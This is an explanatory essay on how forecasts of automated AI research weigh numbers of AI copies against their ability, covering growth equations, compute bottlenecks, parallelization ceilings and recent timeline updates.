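She calls the result very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup of about 12 times. Their reports are weak evidence because people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

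By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain would be surprising if people still did all the choosing and judging at their old speed. Even if agents did everything else instantly, that work could have taken at most a tenth of people's time before AI. If it took more, AI must already be helping with judgement, or the true gain must be smaller. The estimate is sensitive to its starting point: if progress has sped up by a factor of 1.3 instead of two, and methods contributed half of the old pace, the first two steps give a gain in labour of only about 2.6 times. People could then have spent up to 39% of their time on work that AI doesn't speed up.

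Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher living through ten days for every calendar day, not to a team of ten. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people. But her comparison describes the effect on output, which AI could produce by answering faster, running many agents at once or giving better advice.

Companies may also be using far more agents than outside testers can afford. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that companies give their own models something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. A $3,000 experiment is weak evidence of what models could achieve with that much compute.

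Trammell's proposed experiment with larger and larger groups of agents would help show how results change with team size. Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to one lead agent with helpers, and Owen and Bye compared different models, so neither study provides that comparison. A useful version of the experiment would give a problem like SDPO to one, ten and a hundred agents, with enough GPU time for each agent to test its own ideas. It would also score the winning method on fresh training runs, because a larger team has more chances to produce a lucky result.

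## How forecasts of automated research weigh numbers against ability

To forecast automated AI research, someone has to decide how much progress each extra copy of an AI researcher adds. Most forecasters start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

rate of progress = θ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means algorithmic efficiency, or how much a given amount of compute achieves with the best current methods. L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, and 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. The exponent φ (phi) describes how earlier progress affects later progress. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers improves the technology by the same percentage every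 year. If φ is below 1, that percentage falls as the technology advances, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and φ = −1.4 for technology in general. With those values, each time the level of technology doubles, it takes about nine times as many researchers to keep the same percentage growth.

### What 330,000 fast copies are worth

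Suppose a company replaces 1,000 researchers with 330,000 copies of an AI model that are equally able but think 57 times as fast. Crowding reduces the value of the extra copies but not of the speed, because a faster thinker also finishes steps that must be done in order sooner. If research effort is speed times number^λ, the company's effort grows by a factor of 57 × 330^λ.

| λ | Research effort compared with 1,000 people |
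|---|---|
| 1 | about 18,800 times |
| 0.75 | about 4,400 times |
| 0.5 | about 1,035 times |
| 0.2 | about 180 times |

Speed contributes a factor of 57 in every row. At λ = 0.2, having 330 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 3.2. These figures do not include the effect of limited compute for experiments, which could make all of them much smaller.

As with chip research, we can't tell from past progress which row is right. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, we can infer only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which forecasters call r. A λ of 1 with a φ of 0 gives the same ratio as a λ of 0.2 with a φ of 0.8, so both pairs fit the same history. But their predictions for the effect of adding 330,000 copies at once differ a hundredfold.

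### Many mediocre copies before good ones

Companies can run so many copies because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the compute used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. The number grows with the size of the training run. When developers have 100 times as much compute, they typically make the model about ten times as large and train it on ten times as much data. Each copy then takes about ten times as much compute to run, so the larger supply can run about ten times as many copies.

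Lukas Finnveden argues in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) that anyone with enough compute to train a very able AI could already run an enormous number of less able ones. He therefore expects AI to have large effects through quantity before any single system is better than people at everything.

How much extra copies help depends on λ, which is 1 when parallel workers don't crowd each other and lower when they do. Eth and Davidson consider an early system that needs thousands of seconds of thinking to do as much useful work as an expert does in one. Even without crowding, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. A lower λ reduces the benefit of more copies without reducing the penalty for their slowness. If each copy takes 1,000 seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies are worth ten times as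 much as 1,000 experts at λ = 1, but only a tenth as much at λ = 0.5.

Such copies soon need less compute to run. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that running efficiency was doubling about every six months. At that pace, it would improve a thousandfold in five years, though AI could shorten this by speeding up the research.

### When better software pays for more researchers

Once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which find still better algorithms. If this makes progress faster and faster without new hardware, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*.

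Eth and Davidson give the example of a company with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and the company can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. All the doublings would then fit into eight months, so efficiency would become infinite unless some physical limit stopped it.

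The ratio r determines which of these happens. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling takes

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a month and r is 3. Without crowding, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the equation reaches infinity after 81 days. With λ = 0.5, each takes 79% as long, and infinity comes after 145 days. Crowding therefore makes the explosion slower without preventing it, provided r stays the same. Slow progress can also be substantial for a while. At r = 0.7 without crowding, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in the first year.

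Estimates of r cluster near the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists central values of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.9 from language models, all with wide margins of error. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other bottlenecks, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But they list several possible bottlenecks, including compute for experiments, shortages of data and training runs that last three months or more.

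### Waiting for experiments

Liu and colleagues describe Amdahl's law as a hard upper bound on how much parallel work can speed up a project. The law shows how much the waiting matters. Suppose a 100-day research project requires 50 days of sequential thinking, 20 days of work that copies can divide, and 30 days of waiting for training runs.

| Change | Days needed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 330 copies for each researcher | 80 | 1.25 times |
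| Thinking 57 times as fast | 31 | 3.2 times |
| Both | 31 | 3.2 times |
| Both, and experiments take half as long | 16 | 6.3 times |

Once thinking speeds up, experiments take almost all the remaining time. The researchers could use their extra thinking to choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. The main disagreement about compute is over how much this can help.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it. They replace L in the standard equation with a combination of research compute K and thinking L:

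F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows what happens when thinking increases a thousandfold and compute stays fixed, if both start out equal and have equal weight.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times |
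| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace compute. But the companies' models were also growing, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted experiments near the size of the leading models, σ was about zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves almost nothing without more experiments.

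We can't tell from the data which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

If σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion requires φ to be above 1. Even a constant number of human researchers would then eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, it is enough that λ + φ exceeds 1, which is the same as r being above 1.

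Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Small experiments can be misleading, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, but this helps only if experiments on such models remain informative after the best models have become more capable.

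### Counting ability as extra researchers

The discussion so far has assumed that all copies are equally able. Real forecasts also have to account for better researchers, and Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, converts gains in ability into an equivalent increase in the number of researchers. In his illustration, making every researcher one standard deviation more productive might help as much as tripling the number of researchers, with either change making progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that each further standard deviation also multiplies the pace by 1.5. Making progress ten times as fast then takes 5.7 standard deviations, which his method counts as equivalent to having about 500 times as many researchers.

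Davidson doesn't believe that 500 average researchers could match one supergenius. He agrees that assuming endless returns is extremely unrealistic for literal copies. But he expects most of the growth in his "researchers" to come from greater ability, and he thinks greater ability may keep helping after adding more researchers no longer does. His method works if each step in ability is worth about as much as the last. Returns could increase, because the first AI smarter than everyone before it may find many ideas that are easy for it but were almost impossible for anyone else.

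The size of each step is very uncertain. In his central case, Davidson assumes that models trained with ten times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) make researchers' progress four times as fast. Another calculation, based partly on a survey of researchers at AI companies, gave him 2.2 times. After three tenfold increases, progress would be 64 times as fast under the first figure and about 11 times as fast under the second.

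Tadepalli rejects converting numbers into ability for research as a whole. If enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model has two separate quantities. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

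Efficiency can't make up for missing capability, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. If no task can replace another, as in Amdahl's law, AI that does 90% of the tasks can increase research effort at most tenfold, even with unlimited compute. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. Capability can't make up for low efficiency either, because spreading the same compute over more tasks doesn't create more AI labour.

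An explosion requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both were above 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so the supply of AI labour looks more likely than capability to be the bottleneck.

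That conclusion depends on how he measures capability. He assumes that an AI model can do every task up to a certain length and none above it. Each doubling of that length then automates about 60% of the work still left to people. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents could write complete papers and still failed to abandon a bad approach, a decision that may take a person only minutes. If such short decisions are hard to automate, capability is growing more slowly than he estimates. His model also counts better work within a single task as greater efficiency, so it still treats quality and quantity as partly interchangeable.

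In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the overall effect of better models on research productivity, which avoids having to choose an exchange rate between numbers and ability. By their rough estimate, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tripling it again at the same pace takes three times as much research effort. To supply that effort without more people or chips, each point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research effort, so progress would slow if other inputs stopped growing. They add that the gain per point has been rising.

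### Slow companies and research taste

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include several of the people behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post on the group's blog, Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the effect of automation by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

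| Company | Working time | Staff | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | One week | 800 | Nobody better than today's median |
| NormalCorp | One year | 4,000 | As at a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | Everyone world-class |

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do far worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to do only a little better, has to explain the difference. Chan and colleagues argue similarly that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the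 speed.

The number of people plays a small part in this estimate. Greenblatt allows for a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people, but only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so having 50 times as many people makes progress only about three times as fast. Combined with 50 times as much working time, that would make progress about 160 times as fast. His guess of a 20-fold speedup therefore already leaves room for large losses from other limits, such as scarce compute.

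The argument is weakest if companies have already balanced their spending on people and compute. With σ = 0.5 in Whitfill and Wu's formula and both inputs equally important, cutting the amount of thinking to a fiftieth makes research 25 times slower, but multiplying it by 50 only doubles research speed. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but extra water hardly helps. He doubts that the comparison holds for AI, because the field has made progress with amounts of compute that differ by a factor of more than ten million. He also imagines aliens who think more slowly than we do but have the same compute. They would see our researchers as their AutomatedCorp, and could wrongly conclude that faster thinking wouldn't help.

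AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. Unlike Davidson's conversion, it treats research taste separately from coding. More or faster coders let a company run more experiments until compute becomes the limit, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Suppose a thousand times as much coding labour only doubles the number of experiments. Tripling the value of each experiment would then raise the total gain from twofold to sixfold, which no number of extra coders could achieve.

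In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. By November they had changed their minds, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which they infer that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

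| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research speedup per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

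The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company. Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%. Keeping only the runs that match that speedup selects those with unusually fast progress. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' clear rejection of the papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agents, though those agents used earlier models.

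### A ceiling on useful copies

Davidson's conversion and Greenblatt's estimate both assume that extra researchers always help a little. Trammell argues that, at any given time, researchers beyond a certain number add nothing. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the number of researchers available and the number that current parallelization technology can usefully employ.

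Suppose a company can use at most 10,000 researchers at once. The 330,000 copies then count as 10,000, and at λ = 0.5 their advantage over 1,000 people falls from 1,035 times to 180 times. The advantage is the same at λ = 0.2 with no ceiling, so one measurement wouldn't be enough to tell the two cases apart. Adding another million copies would separate them, because the extra copies would help a little at λ = 0.2 with no ceiling but not at all with the ceiling.

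Better tools raise the ceiling, so the outcome depends on how quickly they improve. Trammell describes three cases, assuming that the returns to research would otherwise be high enough for an explosion:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows. The ceiling never gets in the way, and the usual forecast holds.
2. It improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general. An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
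3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may make progress faster, but the pace doesn't keep increasing.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests running his experiment with larger and larger groups of agents on a task such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The point where extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work would show where the ceiling is, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling rises. He also suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT. A large team could have found them all at once if they work independently of each other, but probably not if each depends on the one before.

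A ceiling on the number of useful workers would affect some forecasts much more than others. Limiting AutomatedCorp to 10,000 useful workers instead of 200,000 would reduce their contribution by a factor of only 2.5 at Greenblatt's λ of 0.3. AutomatedCorp would still benefit from its extra working time, although faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. Davidson can reply that most of his extra "researchers" stand for greater ability, and Trammell agrees that greater ability could speed up research without more copies. The ceiling would most affect forecasts that get their acceleration from literal copies.

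### Progress beyond AI research

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that today's kind of AI can drive an explosion. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that language models lack people's ability to keep working out new ideas and building on them. On this view, adding more copies of such models wouldn't supply that ability. He expects it to come from a different, more brain-like learning algorithm, which could then become superintelligent with little further research. In 2026, language models found new ideas for hard open problems in mathematics. This is evidence against a broad version of his doubt, but it is weaker evidence about fields where ideas are hard to check.

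Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research may speed up but objects that METR's findings concern AI research alone. To become superhuman at other work, AI may need data from those fields that faster AI research can't provide. He also thinks that more compute for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, a forecast that attributes the whole speedup to better AI and extrapolates from it would be too early.

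Cunningham and colleagues show how AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, while abilities that matter in the wider economy improve much more slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), also see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. Even if AI designs a treatment quickly, a hospital still has to test it, train its staff and change its procedures. Their position is therefore compatible with very fast progress inside AI companies.

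### How the forecast changes with the exchange rate

Different measurements would settle different parts of the dispute.

| Disagreement | Assumption behind it | Measurement that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How much sudden growth in numbers speeds up research | λ, and whether useful copies have a ceiling | Progress by groups of different sizes in the same time |
| Whether fast thinkers run out of experiments | σ | Teams with randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute |
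| Whether the acceleration sustains itself | r, and the gain from better models | Companies' records of efficiency and research spending |
| Whether it spreads beyond AI research | How well skills carry over to work without quick checks | Progress on open-ended tasks in other fields |

If numbers substitute well for ability, Finnveden's many mediocre AIs can speed up research before any of them matches a top researcher, and the speedup grows with the number of chips. A company with ten times its rival's compute for running AI researchers would then have close to ten times the research effort, as long as thinking could also replace experiments.

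If numbers substitute poorly for ability, the same tenfold advantage raises research effort by only a factor of 1.6, using λ = 0.2. Research then accelerates later, once individual models are fast enough or good enough to make a difference, and the acceleration may be abrupt. It would be hard to predict from the number of chips, so forecasters would do better to track the models' research taste and thinking speed.

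More copies of a model may also substitute well for greater ability only where someone can check the answers. Suppose researchers spend 70% of their time on work that tests can check, such as making code faster, and 30% on choosing directions and judging results. Enough copies could cut the time for the first part to almost nothing, but research would still be at most 3.3 times as fast. A model with better judgement that halved the remaining time would raise the limit to 6.7 times. Adding copies would quickly bring research close to the first limit, but speeding it up further would require better judgement or a way to check more of the work.
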